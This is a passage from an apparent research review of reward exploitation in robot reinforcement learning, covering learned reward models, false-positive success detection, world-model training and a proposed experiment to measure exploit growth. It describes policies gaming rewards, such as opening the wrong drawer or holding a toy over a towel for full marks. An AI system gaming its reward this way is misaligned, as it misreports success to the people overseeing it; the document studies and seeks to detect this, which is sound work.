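Demonstrations were enough for flipping the object. Assembling the dashboard also required corrections, in which an operator takes over when the robot gets stuck and shows it how to recover. These corrections cover situations caused by the robot's own mistakes, which an expert demonstration would rarely include.

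Pretraining further reduces the practice a robot needs. Chen and colleagues ran HIL-SERL from an untrained policy on their eight tasks, with the same number of episodes as ConRFT. HIL-SERL averaged 32 percent success, compared with 96 percent for ConRFT. They note HIL-SERL can eventually master such tasks, but usually needs more than two hours for each.

Later systems still rely on this kind of help. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes training on five physical tasks, each starting with 20 successful demonstrations and continuing with human corrections. The system in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) keeps a large pretrained policy and adds a small one that edits the large policy's actions.

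### Fifteen minutes with a drawer

The shortest ConRFT run taught a Franka arm to open a drawer. Chen and colleagues first collected examples of success and failure to train the classifier, then recorded 20 demonstrations. They used these to train a critic and a new output layer for Octo-small, a pretrained vision-language-action model. At this stage, before any practice, the arm opened the drawer in 6 of 20 trials.

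The robot then practiced in episodes of up to 100 steps, or ten seconds, with the policy sending ten commands a second. A scripted motion reset the task after each attempt, with the starting position varying by 3 cm. The robot received 10 points when the classifier labeled the drawer open and lost 0.05 points at every step. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, opening the drawer on step 62 would score about 6.9 points, opening it on step 32 would score 8.4, and running out of time would score −5.

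Updates started once the buffer held 100 transitions, which one failed full-length attempt could supply. The learner then trained while the arm kept moving. An operator could take over with a SpaceMouse, a three-dimensional joystick, and the system added these corrections to the demonstrations. Throughout the run, part of the training objective rewarded the policy for imitating the human data.

After 15 minutes, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 test trials, and the average episode had shortened from 62 steps to 32. At the pace of the longer sessions, 15 minutes is enough for about 30 episodes, though the scripted reset may have allowed more. Even with 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent.

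The operator's corrections probably account for much of the improvement. In the same number of episodes, a method that only imitated the corrections raised success from 35 to 80 percent. A reinforcement learning method without corrections raised it from 35 to 60 percent, and HIL-SERL, which started from an untrained policy, reached only 10 percent. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the exact differences are uncertain.

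The task also left little room for the exploit in *CriticHack*. The instruction was "Open the drawer", so the robot did not have to work out which of several drawers to open. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how it would have behaved with several drawers and a reward that ignored which one it opened.

### New situations and distance moved

A small sample budget limits how many new situations a robot encounters. An exploit with a base rate of one in a thousand episodes has a 5 percent chance of appearing at least once in 50 episodes and a 39 percent chance in 500, but it is almost certain to appear in 5,040. The budgets in the table therefore offer real protection against exploits this rare, at least until training makes them more common.

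Later episodes may also explore less than early ones. HIL-SERL mapped where the arm went while learning to insert the memory card. Its movements gradually formed a funnel from the starting positions to the slot, concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections. Another hundred episodes inside that funnel would probably uncover fewer new failures than the first hundred did.

But the amount of practice doesn't determine how far the policy moves from its starting point. Wu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with Dreamer, a world-model method, and with SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm. With Dreamer, the robot rolled off its back within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. With SAC and a similarly small amount of practice, it learned to roll over but never stood up. The comparison is based on a single run of each method.

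Training can move a policy further from its starting point than choosing the best of the same number of episodes would. If an untrained arm would insert the memory card once in a thousand episodes, a policy that always succeeds must have a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from the untrained one, but choosing the best of 670 episodes gives only 5.5 nats. Repeated updates and human data make up the difference.

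The distance can be far greater when measured in motor commands. The final Jenga policy had almost no randomness in its three force commands. If training had cut the random variation in each command to a tenth of its original size, without changing the average command, that change alone would add 1.8 nats per command, or about 108 nats for all three commands over 20 steps. Much of this distance may not affect which outcomes occur.

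A large rise in success also doesn't always require a large change in the policy. Going from 30 to 100 percent, as in the drawer run, requires a KL divergence of at least 1.2 nats from the starting policy, about the same as choosing the best of eight attempts. A run that starts near zero percent success is better evidence that a few hundred episodes can change a policy greatly.

In HIL-SERL and ConRFT, human data guided the policy towards behaviour that a person had shown to work, so we can't infer from their training speed how quickly a reward alone would change a policy. DayDreamer is better evidence because its robots had no demonstrations. *RL Token* (2026) describes practice as a way for robots to discover strategies that nobody demonstrated.

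A physical run may therefore be long enough to include an exploit that the starting policy already performs often. Before any reinforcement learning, the physical arm in *CriticHack* opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials. At that rate, 30 episodes would include two to three such failures on average, with a 93 percent chance of at least one. If the reward ranked real successes higher, fast learning could soon remove these failures.

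DSRL raised some success rates from 20 to 90 percent in under 50 episodes by making the original policy use behaviour it could already produce. Learning this fast would be harmful if the reward ranked an exploit above the intended behaviour. If the policy could already produce the exploit and was rewarded for it just as consistently, there is no obvious reason why the robot would need more episodes to learn it.

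## Physical-robot reports: what was exploited, and why it may look mild

At least one physical arm seems to have learned an exploit this quickly. Liang and colleagues used DSRL to improve π₀, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on a task that it initially completed 20 percent of the time. One run took its reward from their own model, Robometer, and another from RoboReward. The reward model also determined when the task was finished, so a person only had to put the objects back. Success rose to 85 percent in at most 45 minutes with Robometer, but only to 55 percent with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to false positives. RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot did something unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. These scores ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

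The Robometer run lasted 10,000 time steps. If the RoboReward run was equally long, and resets took about as long as in the ConRFT sessions, the wrong behaviour took hold within roughly a hundred episodes. Moving the wrong object was already one of π₀'s usual errors, so the robot didn't have to discover it. This suggests that a small sample budget doesn't protect a robot from its own common mistakes.

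Success still nearly tripled with RoboReward, so exploitation again grew without overoptimization. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so a gap between 85 and 55 percent could be chance. The results were clearer on a longer, two-stage task, where the reward model also decided when the robot should move to the second stage. Success rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer and stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward.

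RoboReward's developers trained it to give one score to a finished episode, but Liang and colleagues also used it to detect success while an episode was still running. That gave it more chances to be wrong, so this case is weaker evidence against RoboReward.

### RoboReward in its developers' own runs

Lee and colleagues got better results when they asked RoboReward for a single score at the end of each episode. They also used the larger version, with 8 billion parameters instead of 4 billion. They too used DSRL to improve an existing policy, on a six-jointed WidowX 250 arm. For comparison, they repeated the training with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, and again with scores from a person who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure.

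Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, so the robot made at least 86 attempts. The replay buffer also held 20 earlier attempts by the starting policy. These were the success rates over 20 trials:

| Reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person's verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

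Chance could explain the small gaps between RoboReward and the person, but not the gaps between Gemini and the person. All three rewards had the same sample budget, so the budget can't explain why the robot ended at 10 percent on the monkey task with one reward and 75 percent with another.

RoboReward's good result on the drawer provides little evidence about wrong-object failures, because the drawer was a wooden box with one handle and the robot had no wrong drawer to open.

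Lee and colleagues had already trained simulated policies on three tasks, using reward models of varying quality, and measured each model's average error on episodes it had not seen. More accurate models produced better final policies, with a correlation of 0.83. These runs continued until performance levelled off, and their warm-up alone took at least 24,000 steps, four times the length of a whole hardware run. So accuracy on unseen episodes remained informative in long training, at least on these tasks. *CriticHack* gives a reason not to rely on it alone, because Robometer had good overall accuracy there but failed to tell the drawers apart.

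Lee and colleagues also published three of Gemini's scoring mistakes on real footage. In the first, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini gave 5 out of 5. In the second, the robot opened the drawer, but Gemini gave 2. In the third, the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel, but Gemini gave 5. When asked to describe the first video, Gemini described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling.

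The robot could exploit the reward by holding the monkey above the towel, which would earn full marks without letting go. We don't know whether it learned to do this. After training with Gemini's scores, it failed 18 of its 20 monkey trials, but the success rate doesn't show whether it was still holding the monkey when those trials ended or had simply missed or dropped it.

### When most rewards go to failures

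False positives do the most harm when a robot rarely succeeds. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) describes a program that used a sock's shape and area to detect whether a robot had folded it. The program misclassified roughly 20 percent of failures and 20 percent of successes. Suppose a robot with such a detector makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 5. The detector rewards 4 successes and 19 failures, so 19 of the 23 rewards go to failed attempts. If the robot succeeds in 50 attempts instead, the same detector rewards 40 successes and 10 failures.

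A run of 100 episodes that starts at 5 percent success may spend most of its time with false successes outnumbering real ones. In this respect a small sample budget makes the problem worse, because the run ends before that ratio has time to reverse.

A classifier trained on 301 successful and 438 failed episodes helped only a little with the socks, and its validation error was still about 15 percent. The robot in that project learned by imitation, so no algorithm was searching for the classifier's mistakes.

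A policy can't exploit a classifier's random mistakes, but it can learn to hold a toy above a towel if the classifier reliably accepts that as success. Good negative examples make exploitation harder, as Singh and colleagues argued, and people who train physical robots often supply the most important ones by hand. For some HIL-SERL tasks, Luo and colleagues recorded extra examples of false positives and false negatives to improve the classifier. *PAKT* (2026) describes collecting about 3,000 negative and 1,500 positive images for each task before training. The negatives deliberately included half-inserted parts and memory modules touching the wrong slot, an error very similar to a wrong-object failure.

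*PAKT*'s classifier then stayed frozen during reinforcement learning. If a robot trained with a reward like this shows no exploitation after 300 episodes, the extra negative examples explain that at least as well as the small number of episodes does.

### Success after 30, 60 and 90 episodes

One hardware study varied the number of episodes while keeping the reward fixed, so it partly tests the growth claim. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*RARM*, 2026) trained a two-armed robot on four tasks and tested it after 30, 60 and 90 episodes. They compared three rewards: a sparse reward for success, Robometer, and their own reward model, RARM.

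RARM needs one video of a successful attempt. It cuts the video into overlapping five-frame clips and gives each clip a progress value between 0 and 1 based on its position in the video. During training, a network finds the clip that best matches the robot's latest frames. The robot earns a reward of 1 only if the match is good enough and the clip is further along than any it has reached before. Holding a promising pose therefore earns no further reward after the first time.

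Each clip has its own threshold for a good enough match. Yang and colleagues set it by comparing the demonstration with itself and subtracting 0.5 from the clip's highest score. Frames that resemble nothing in the demonstration leave the progress estimate unchanged.

The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials. The last row adds up the four tasks, so it is out of 120.

| Task | Before training | Sparse reward, after 30 / 60 / 90 episodes | Robometer, after 30 / 60 / 90 | RARM, after 30 / 60 / 90 |
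|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 16 / 19 / 23 | 17 / 18 / 20 | 19 / 23 / 29 |
| Taking an eraser out of a box | 5 | 9 / 15 / 20 | 13 / 17 / 20 | 17 / 21 / 25 |
| Passing a container between arms | 2 | 5 / 12 / 14 | 3 / 4 / 5 | 14 / 22 / 23 |
| Folding a shirt | 2 | 2 / 3 / 7 | 4 / 9 / 9 | 4 / 12 / 25 |
| All four | 19 | 32 / 49 / 64 | 37 / 48 / 54 | 54 / 78 / 102 |

Success never fell from one test to the next for any task or reward, so overoptimization in the strict sense did not appear within 90 episodes. The budget hypothesis predicts this result, but so does every other explanation of mild exploitation.

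The totals are weak evidence that a learned reward's errors matter more as training continues. Robometer was slightly ahead of the sparse reward after 30 episodes, level after 60 and behind after 90. But a learned reward that teaches the easy part of a task quickly and doesn't help with the rest would produce the same pattern, and the final gap of 10 successes in 120 is small enough to be chance.

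The hand-over task suggests the opposite. After 60 training episodes, the robot had 4 successes with Robometer and 12 with the sparse reward. After 90, it had 5 and 14. Chance in the test trials alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, but luck in the training runs could, since the table seems to show one run per reward. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result to unreliable progress estimates. If they are right, a learned reward held the robot back within 60 episodes of 12 decisions each. Training with Robometer for 90 episodes instead of 30 added only 2 successes, whereas using RARM instead of Robometer added 11 after just 30 episodes.

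Nobody knows whether the robot was exploiting Robometer here. Yang and colleagues note that a good reward for this task must credit coordination between the two arms rather than either arm alone. A robot that had learned to collect reward for apparent progress by lifting the container and waiting would fail the test, as would one that kept dropping the container.

Their clearest evidence of misplaced reward comes from two recorded attempts at folding the shirt, one successful and one failed. They scored both with several models, giving a point each time a model's progress estimate reached a new high. Under this rule, the failed attempt received 88 percent as much reward as the successful one with Robometer and 50 percent with RARM. Without RARM's threshold, the failed attempt received 1.89 times as much as the successful one. This is only one pair of videos, but it shows how a progress reward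 can give more reward to a failure than to a success when weak matches count.

None of these studies appears to record when a policy first began to favour a false success, so the length of each run gives only an upper limit. That limit is probably around a hundred episodes in the case where RoboReward rewarded the wrong objects. We can say only that the damage to learning was visible after about a hundred episodes for Gemini and 60 for Robometer on the hand-over task. The lid-on-pot runs by Gumbsch and colleagues showed a similar loss after about 100.

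### What a policy can't do, and what people don't let it do

Most physical runs begin with demonstrations, and many keep training on them, which could keep exploitation mild at any sample budget. If demonstrations were the main reason it is mild, a run ten times as long would show no more exploitation, and removing the demonstrations would increase it even in a short run.

The DSRL runs are an extreme case, because the robot can't learn a movement that the frozen original policy would never make. This probably rules out many strange exploits. But π₀ sometimes moved the wrong object, and RoboReward reinforced this behaviour. The selectors in Luo and colleagues' *CriticHack* also had a frozen policy, and they still exploited Robometer heavily.

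Human supervisors may do more than small sample budgets to keep exploitation mild. They correct the robot during an episode, reset the scene, decide which attempts succeeded and stop runs that are going badly. If exploitation is mild because of them, it should increase when they leave, even if the number of episodes stays the same. The runs by Liang and colleagues fit this prediction, since a reward model had replaced the human judge of success. A person watching would have seen that the robot was holding the wrong object and withheld the reward.

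The comparison with Lee and colleagues' runs is suggestive at best, because the robots, tasks and versions of RoboReward all differed. But more laboratories may soon be in the same position as Liang and colleagues. RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, a guide to open training software, describes a set-up in which an image classifier alone determines whether the arm has succeeded and triggers the reset. In the guide's example, any success probability below 0.8 counts as zero. People label images before training starts, but no human judgment enters the reward after that.

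Supervision also changes the reward. An engineer who notices a false positive from the reward classifier may collect more negative examples and start again, as the extra HIL-SERL images suggest. The published run then uses the repaired classifier, and the sample budget leaves out the episodes in which any exploitation of the earlier classifier happened.

### Rewards that leave little to exploit

In some physical runs, such as HIL-SERL's Jenga run, a person decides whether each attempt succeeded, so there is no learned reward to exploit. These runs are not evidence that hardware resists reward exploitation. If this explanation is right, runs judged by a person should stay free of exploitation at any length, while runs with a learned reward can be exploited early. Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well, since using Gemini's scores led to far fewer successes than using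 a person's with the same budget.

A sparse reward protects the robot only when it correctly separates success from failure. A sparse reward predicted by a network can be worse than a graded one. In their simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues trained one network to predict success or failure and others to estimate progress. Policies trained on the progress estimates learned nearly as fast as those trained on the true reward, while the policy trained on the success predictions did significantly worse.

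Correct success labels can also limit the damage from errors in a learned reward. Yang and colleagues trained simulated robots for a million steps on progress rewards plus a bonus for true success. On a set of long tasks, the policies trained with Robometer still succeeded in about 49 percent of trials, compared with 96 percent for RARM. The bonus may be why the much longer training did not drive success to zero. On their physical robot, an operator recorded success or failure after every episode, but it isn't clear whether that label also entered the reward in the Robometer runs. If it did, those runs understate the damage Robometer's errors would do alone.

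The absence of simulator errors is a weaker explanation. If it were correct, simulated robots would exploit their rewards more even with the same number of episodes, and their exploits would fail on a real arm. Exploits that depend on impossible physics would fail, but the wrong-drawer behaviour from *CriticHack* carried over to hardware, and Gemini's false positives occurred on footage of a real robot.

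### Results that nobody counts or publishes

A success rate puts every failure into one category. If this is the main reason physical robots look well behaved, the exploits are already in the recordings, and someone could find them without further training. To check, a person could watch the 25 failed hand-overs from the last Robometer test, or the 18 failed monkey trials, sort them by what the robot did, and see whether the failures that scored well had become more common since the start of training.

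The small number of trials also makes exploits harder to detect, since an uncommon one may easily not occur in 20 attempts. When a robot's success rate rises from 20 to 55 percent, that looks like an improvement, and few people would look for a pattern in the 45 percent of attempts that still fail.

Reward exploitation on physical robots may also look mild because some failed runs are never published. A laboratory that sees its own reward model fail will usually fix the model before writing the paper. It has less reason to leave out the failures of a competitor's model, since they make its own look better. If selective publication explains the apparent mildness, bad results on hardware should appear mostly in comparison runs and rarely in runs that use the researchers' own reward.

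In 2026, Lee and colleagues reported good results with RoboReward and poor ones with Gemini. Liang and colleagues then reported good results with Robometer and poor ones with RoboReward. In the study by Yang and colleagues, RARM did well and Robometer did worse than a plain success signal on the hand-over task. Each new model may have been better than the last. But researchers also choose tasks that suit their method and know best how to tune it, so they may exaggerate the weaknesses of other models and miss those of their own. Three papers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

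### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test needs one robot, one fixed reward, several sample budgets and a record of outcomes that does not depend on the reward. For example, researchers could instruct the robot to open one of two drawers in a chest, starting with a policy that opens the wrong drawer in a known share of attempts, say 8 percent. Each run would last 1,000 episodes, and the researchers would save the policy after 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. Half of the runs would use the learned visual reward, and the other half would use a reward based on a position sensor on the correct drawer, to show how much of any change comes from practice alone.

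Sensors on both drawers should record every episode, but the learner must never see the wrong drawer's reading. This gives three counts for each stage of training: successes, wrong-drawer failures and everything else. A reward model is not accurate enough to replace these sensors. When Liang and colleagues used the reward model Robometer to detect failures in 100 real episodes, its F1 score, which penalizes missed failures and false alarms, averaged 0.81 out of 1 and was only 0.58 on towel folding.

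The wording of the instruction has to stay fixed as well. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave reward models the same robot videos with different wordings of the same instruction. When the new wording described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse, RoboReward's larger version gave both failing and passing scores to 11 percent of the videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model, did so for 61 percent. An exploit might therefore exist under one wording but not another. Rescoring the stored videos with several wordings would reveal this without extra robot time.

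The number of training runs matters more than the number of test trials, because chance differences in training affect every trial of the resulting policy. In their main simulated comparison, Luo and colleagues had five runs per reward and used an exact permutation test, which asks how often a random division of the runs into two groups would separate them as strongly. Their p-value of 0.008 is the lowest the test can give with ten runs, corresponding to 2 of the 252 possible divisions. The minimum is 0.1 with three runs per reward and 0.03 with four, so the experiment needs at least four runs per reward to get below 0.05. At the pace of the ConRFT sessions, eight runs of 1,000 episodes would take about 70 hours of robot time.

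Testing the saved policies also takes longer than usual, because an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 20 percent requires about 130 independent trials per condition. The researchers should mix the conditions within each day. In *CriticHack*'s hardware trials, one condition ran after the other three, so a change in the robot or the lighting could have affected it alone.

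Testing the rival explanations would take a few more runs. The laboratory should leave the demonstrations out of the training batches in some runs, let an operator correct the robot in some, and carry out some in a simulated copy of the workspace with the same limit of 1,000 episodes. It would also have to announce every run beforehand and publish all the results.

| If exploitation looks mild because of | The experiment should show |
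|---|---|
| Small sample budgets | Few wrong-drawer failures after 100 episodes and many more after 1,000, but only with the learned reward |
| Demonstrations | Little growth even by 1,000 episodes, unless the batches contain no demonstrations |
| Human supervision | Growth within 100 episodes when nobody intervenes, and little when an operator does |
| Human success verdicts | Growth within 100 episodes with the learned reward, and none with the correct one |
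| The absence of simulator errors | More exploitation in the simulated copy than on the robot after equally many episodes |
| Tests that record only success | Wrong-drawer failures rising early while the success rate also rises |
| Selective publication | Exploitation in a larger share of the announced runs than in published ones |

Several rows could be true at once. If exploitation grew early with the learned reward, for example, earlier runs could have looked clean because of human verdicts, success-only tests, or both.

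Researchers can use a common failure, such as the wrong drawer, to test whether exploitation grows, but not whether a small budget prevents discovery, because the robot makes the mistake from the start. To test discovery, they could plant a fault in the reward, as EleutherAI did with its coding problems. For example, they might add a full reward whenever the gripper touches a certain patch of the table, and move the patch to change how often the starting policy touches it by accident. If that policy touches the patch in one of every 1,000 episodes, the chance of at least one touch is about 10 percent in 100 episodes and 63 percent in 1,000. If having few episodes protects robots, exploitation should begin later when accidental touches are rarer, much as it did for the language models of Lyu and colleagues.

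A last set of runs would separate the effect of collecting more episodes from the effect of training longer on them. A robot with 1,000 episodes normally makes ten times as many gradient updates as one with 100, so comparing the two budgets directly changes both factors. Some 100-episode runs should therefore continue training on their stored data until they have made as many updates as the longest runs. If wrong-drawer failures then increase as much as they do in the longest runs, the shortage of episodes was not preventing the exploit, and a laboratory could produce it without collecting more episodes.

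## World-model experiments: training on imagined episodes

Training longer on stored episodes lets a policy learn more from a fixed number of physical attempts. A learned world model can also generate attempts that the robot never made, so a policy can practise thousands of times after only a few hundred real episodes. If physical robots avoid reward exploitation mainly because they can't search for long, training on imagined episodes should remove much of that protection.

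Many recent world models are video generators that researchers have adapted to take motor commands as input. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a network as a world model only if its predictions depend on the robot's actions in a way that is useful for control, so generating plausible videos is not enough.

### From real episodes to imagined ones

*VLAW* illustrates the training loop. A Franka arm first made 50 real attempts at each of five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and drawing a circle, with each attempt labeled a success or failure. The researchers used these episodes to fine-tune a world model already trained on that type of robot, then ran the policy inside it. Starting from a recorded image, the policy generated about a second of movement, the world model generated video of the predicted result, and the policy used those frames to select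 its next movement. A reward model then classified each finished video as a success or failure.

The policy then trained on the real successes and the imagined episodes that the reward model accepted. The updated policy made another 50 attempts per task on the physical arm, which helped correct the world model for a second round.

DayDreamer, the system that taught a four-legged robot to walk in an hour, used an earlier form of this loop. *Physical AI* describes how DayDreamer kept updating its world model and policy while the newest policy collected more experience. An error in the world model could therefore mislead the policy only until the robot's next attempts exposed the error. DayDreamer calculated rewards from sensor readings using formulas, so the policy had no learned visual reward to exploit.

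Two other systems give the policy more time inside the world model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each imagined episode relative to others in its group. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built on WoVR and added a network that estimates how reliable each piece of imagined video is. Both used the LIBERO simulator as a stand-in for reality in their main experiments, then tested policies on physical robots.

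| Training | Real episodes | Imagined episodes | Imagined per real |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAW, one task in one round | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| VLAW, five tasks over two rounds | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |
| WoVR, one group of LIBERO tasks | 2,500 (simulated) | – | – |
| WoVR, three tasks on a Franka arm | 360 | – | – |
| WoVR, three tasks on an AgileX Piper arm | 570 | – | – |
| HaWMPO, one group of LIBERO tasks | – | at least 1,600 | – |

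A dash marks a missing figure. The HaWMPO estimate assumes that each of its 200 training steps ran all eight of its parallel imagined environments at least once. The ratio measures how much extra search a world model makes possible, but only VLAW reports enough to calculate it.

Even ten imagined episodes per real one make a rare behaviour much more likely to appear at least once. They also add exploits that don't exist on the robot if the world model is wrong, for example if it predicts that brushing a drawer's handle will open the drawer.

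More practice inside a world model can also teach useful behaviour. Jiang and colleagues compared WoVR with ordinary GRPO, giving each 2,500 simulator episodes per group of tasks. The starting policies, trained on one demonstration per task, averaged 40.5 percent success. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 44.6 percent and WoVR to 69.5 percent. WoVR's policies therefore learned more from a fixed number of episodes outside the world model. Whether the added practice increased the opportunity for exploitation as much depends on the errors that the policy can find.

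### Failures that look like successes

World models tend to make errors in the policy's favour because they are trained mostly on videos of successful demonstrations, which contain few examples of a grasp slipping or a block falling. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a published world model, Cosmos Policy, on 484 action sequences that they had confirmed would fail. The model gave 79 percent of them a predicted value above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for a success-like prediction. Its average values for successful and failing actions were almost identical.

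A policy would learn little from a world model whose predictions look equally good whatever the policy does. Exploitation requires errors that make some failing actions look better than successful ones.

*VLAW* measured such errors by replaying the robot's recorded actions in the world model and comparing predicted with real outcomes in 50 short clips of the robot touching objects. After training on expert demonstrations alone, the world model predicted success in 11 of the 20 clips where the robot had failed. After further training on the policy's own episodes, it did so in 1 of the 20. The number of real successes that it predicted as failures rose from 2 to 4 out of 30.

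The reward model also makes mistakes. When *VLAW*'s reward model output only yes or no, it accepted 8 of 18 failed episodes and 15 of 22 successful ones. If these rates also apply to imagined video, a failing sequence of actions would earn a reward about 58 percent of the time with the first world model and 46 percent with the improved one, either because the video wrongly shows success or because the reward model misclassifies a video of failure. Improving the world model helps little when the reward is this unreliable, so the stricter threshold that *VLAW* used for its rewards was probably essential.

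Both samples are small, and the calculation assumes that errors are random, but training pushes a policy toward the cases where errors occur most reliably.

VLAW limits the search for exploits because its policy only imitates accepted episodes. If the reward model accepts half of all imagined episodes, perfect imitation can at most double any exploit's share of episodes in one round. Generating ten times as many episodes wouldn't raise that limit, though it would make rare exploits more likely to appear among the examples.

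Over two rounds on the physical robot, VLAW raised average success from 46.0 to 86.8 percent. A policy that imitated only the real successes, with the same number of physical attempts, reached 75.2 percent. On the drawing task, cutting the imagined episodes from 500 to 250 lowered success. At this scale, extra imagined practice therefore helped more than it hurt. The researchers didn't count exploits, so some could have become more common while success rose.

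### When imagined success outruns real success

GRPO can move a policy further than VLAW's imitation because it updates the policy repeatedly and each new batch of imagined episodes comes from the updated policy. Jiang and colleagues tracked success during training in both WoVR's world model and LIBERO. While the world model stayed fixed, imagined success could keep rising as the gap between it and success in LIBERO widened.

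The growth claim predicts this widening gap, with imagined success as the proxy reward, but the gap doesn't show that any particular exploit spread. The policy may have moved into situations where the world model was less accurate. Success in LIBERO also ended well above its starting point. The evidence therefore supports growing overconfidence more strongly than overoptimization.

WoVR has three protections against these errors. The first is to always include the episode's real first frame in the world model's input. The model generates video in short chunks and feeds the latest frames back in as input, so small errors can build up over a long episode. Including the real first frame helps keep objects from drifting or disappearing.

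The second protection starts some imagined episodes close to the point where the policy usually fails. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, an imagined episode from the start of the task ended in success, although the real attempt had failed. When the imagined episode started just before the failure, the world model had less time to make errors and predicted the failure correctly.

The third, WoVR, trains its first world model on 1,500 episodes from the original policy and improves the policy inside that model. It then returns to the real environment once, collecting 1,000 episodes from the improved policy to update the world model. After this update, success in imagined episodes matched success in the real environment more closely.

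Jiang and colleagues removed the last two protections separately and measured average success on two groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Version of WoVR | Average success |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| 1,500 episodes from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 episodes from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 updated, always starting at the beginning | 79.7% |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 updated, with some later starts | 82.5% |

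Collecting another 1,000 episodes with the original policy added only 1.7 points, while collecting them with the updated policy added 6.7. The choice of policy therefore mattered more than the amount of data. Even the least protected version in the table gained almost 26 points over the original policy, so errors in the world model reduced the benefit of imagined practice but didn't eliminate it.

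The physical tests are a harder case because Jiang and colleagues saved time by not updating the world model with new episodes. Instead, they collected the initial episodes with several versions of the starting policy, to give the world model a wider range of behaviour to learn from. Success rose on all six tasks, with totals going from 46 to 72 out of 90 trials on the Franka arm and from 14 to 26 out of 90 on the less precise Piper arm. A world model trained on 120 to 210 real episodes per task was evidently good enough for the policy to learn from, even without corrections during training.

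### Discounting video that looks unreliable

HaWMPO leaves the world model fixed and reduces the reward for doubtful predictions. Its extra network gives each chunk of imagined video an unreliability score H, and the reward becomes

(1 − α × H) × R,

where R is the original reward and α sets the strength of the discount. To train this network, Chen and colleagues compared generated chunks with video of what had really happened after the same actions.

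On 50 human-labelled chunks, the network separated unreliable predictions from reliable ones with an AUROC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality scored 0.31, worse than chance, so checking whether imagined video looks sharp would be a poor way to catch a false success.

The discount had mixed effects on success in LIBERO:

| Group of tasks | Without discount, after 80 / 120 / 200 steps | With discount, after 80 / 120 / 200 steps |
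|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.6% / 64.6% / 69.2% | 73.2% / 74.4% / 77.2% |
| Object | 50.4% / 54.2% / 49.6% | 52.8% / 52.8% / 52.2% |
| Goal | 60.4% / 62.4% / 64.0% | 60.2% / 60.6% / 61.6% |

On the Object tasks, success without the discount rose and then fell by 4.6 points. The policy may have begun to overoptimize, but if each figure comes from 500 test episodes, as the rounding suggests, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. Success on the other two task groups was still rising at the end, with or without the discount.

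These runs used α = 0.3. On the Goal tasks, a full-strength discount (α = 1) raised final success to 66.2 percent, slightly above the unprotected policy. The best α therefore differed between task groups, and an engineer would need tests outside the world model to find it.

GRPO's normalization can also cancel the formula's discount. With α = 0.3, a false success still earns at least 70 percent of the full reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one episode in a group of eight earns 0.7 and the others earn nothing, that episode gets the same score as if it had earned 1. The discount helps only when the group also contains successes to which the network assigns higher confidence. On a task where the policy almost never succeeds, training could therefore reinforce a false success as strongly as it would without the discount.

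A physical G1 robot succeeded in 27 of 40 trials before reinforcement learning, 29 after training with WoVR and 32 after training with HaWMPO. These results are encouraging, but with so few trials, chance could easily explain the differences.

### Mistakes that only the new policy makes

A world model can become less reliable because the policy has improved. Suppose the original policy misses a cup by several centimetres, and the world model learns to predict those misses. After training, the policy misses by only a few millimetres. The world model's training data contains few of these near misses, which look very much like successful grasps.

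In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that existing video world models often showed the robot succeeding when a small movement error had actually made it fail, and they designed their system to address this. For each new task, they therefore collected roughly 50 successful episodes and 50 failures, many of which had nearly succeeded. Their world model learned to predict the reward along with the video. After each round of imagined training, the updated policy made new attempts in its target environment, and these became training data for the next world model.

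On a physical Franka arm, the first round raised success by 23.4 percentage points on one task and 13.3 on the other. After the second round, the total gains were 36.7 and 26.6 points. Liu and colleagues take the second gain as evidence for updating the two models together. But the second round also trained the policy further, so the gain may not come entirely from correcting the world model.

In tests on 50 samples per task, the predicted reward matched the real outcome 94 percent of the time for placing a cup but only 78 percent of the time for pushing a cube. A policy may be able to exploit these errors if the same kind of failure keeps getting the wrong score.

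New failures from the policy may not always be the best examples for repairing a world model. When a training set contains only one action from each starting situation, the model can learn to predict the outcome from the scene and ignore the action. Xu and colleagues addressed this by altering successful demonstrations, for instance by making the gripper release an object too early, and running the altered actions to see the results. With equal numbers of failures, these examples produced a gap of 0.124 between the predicted values of successful and failing actions, compared with 0.014 for new failures from the policy.

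The main test on LIBERO used the same kinds of alteration as the training data, which probably favoured the method. But the repair also worked on a physical arm. In two evaluations, a world model trained on successful demonstrations made success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failures before the repair and 10 of 30 after it.

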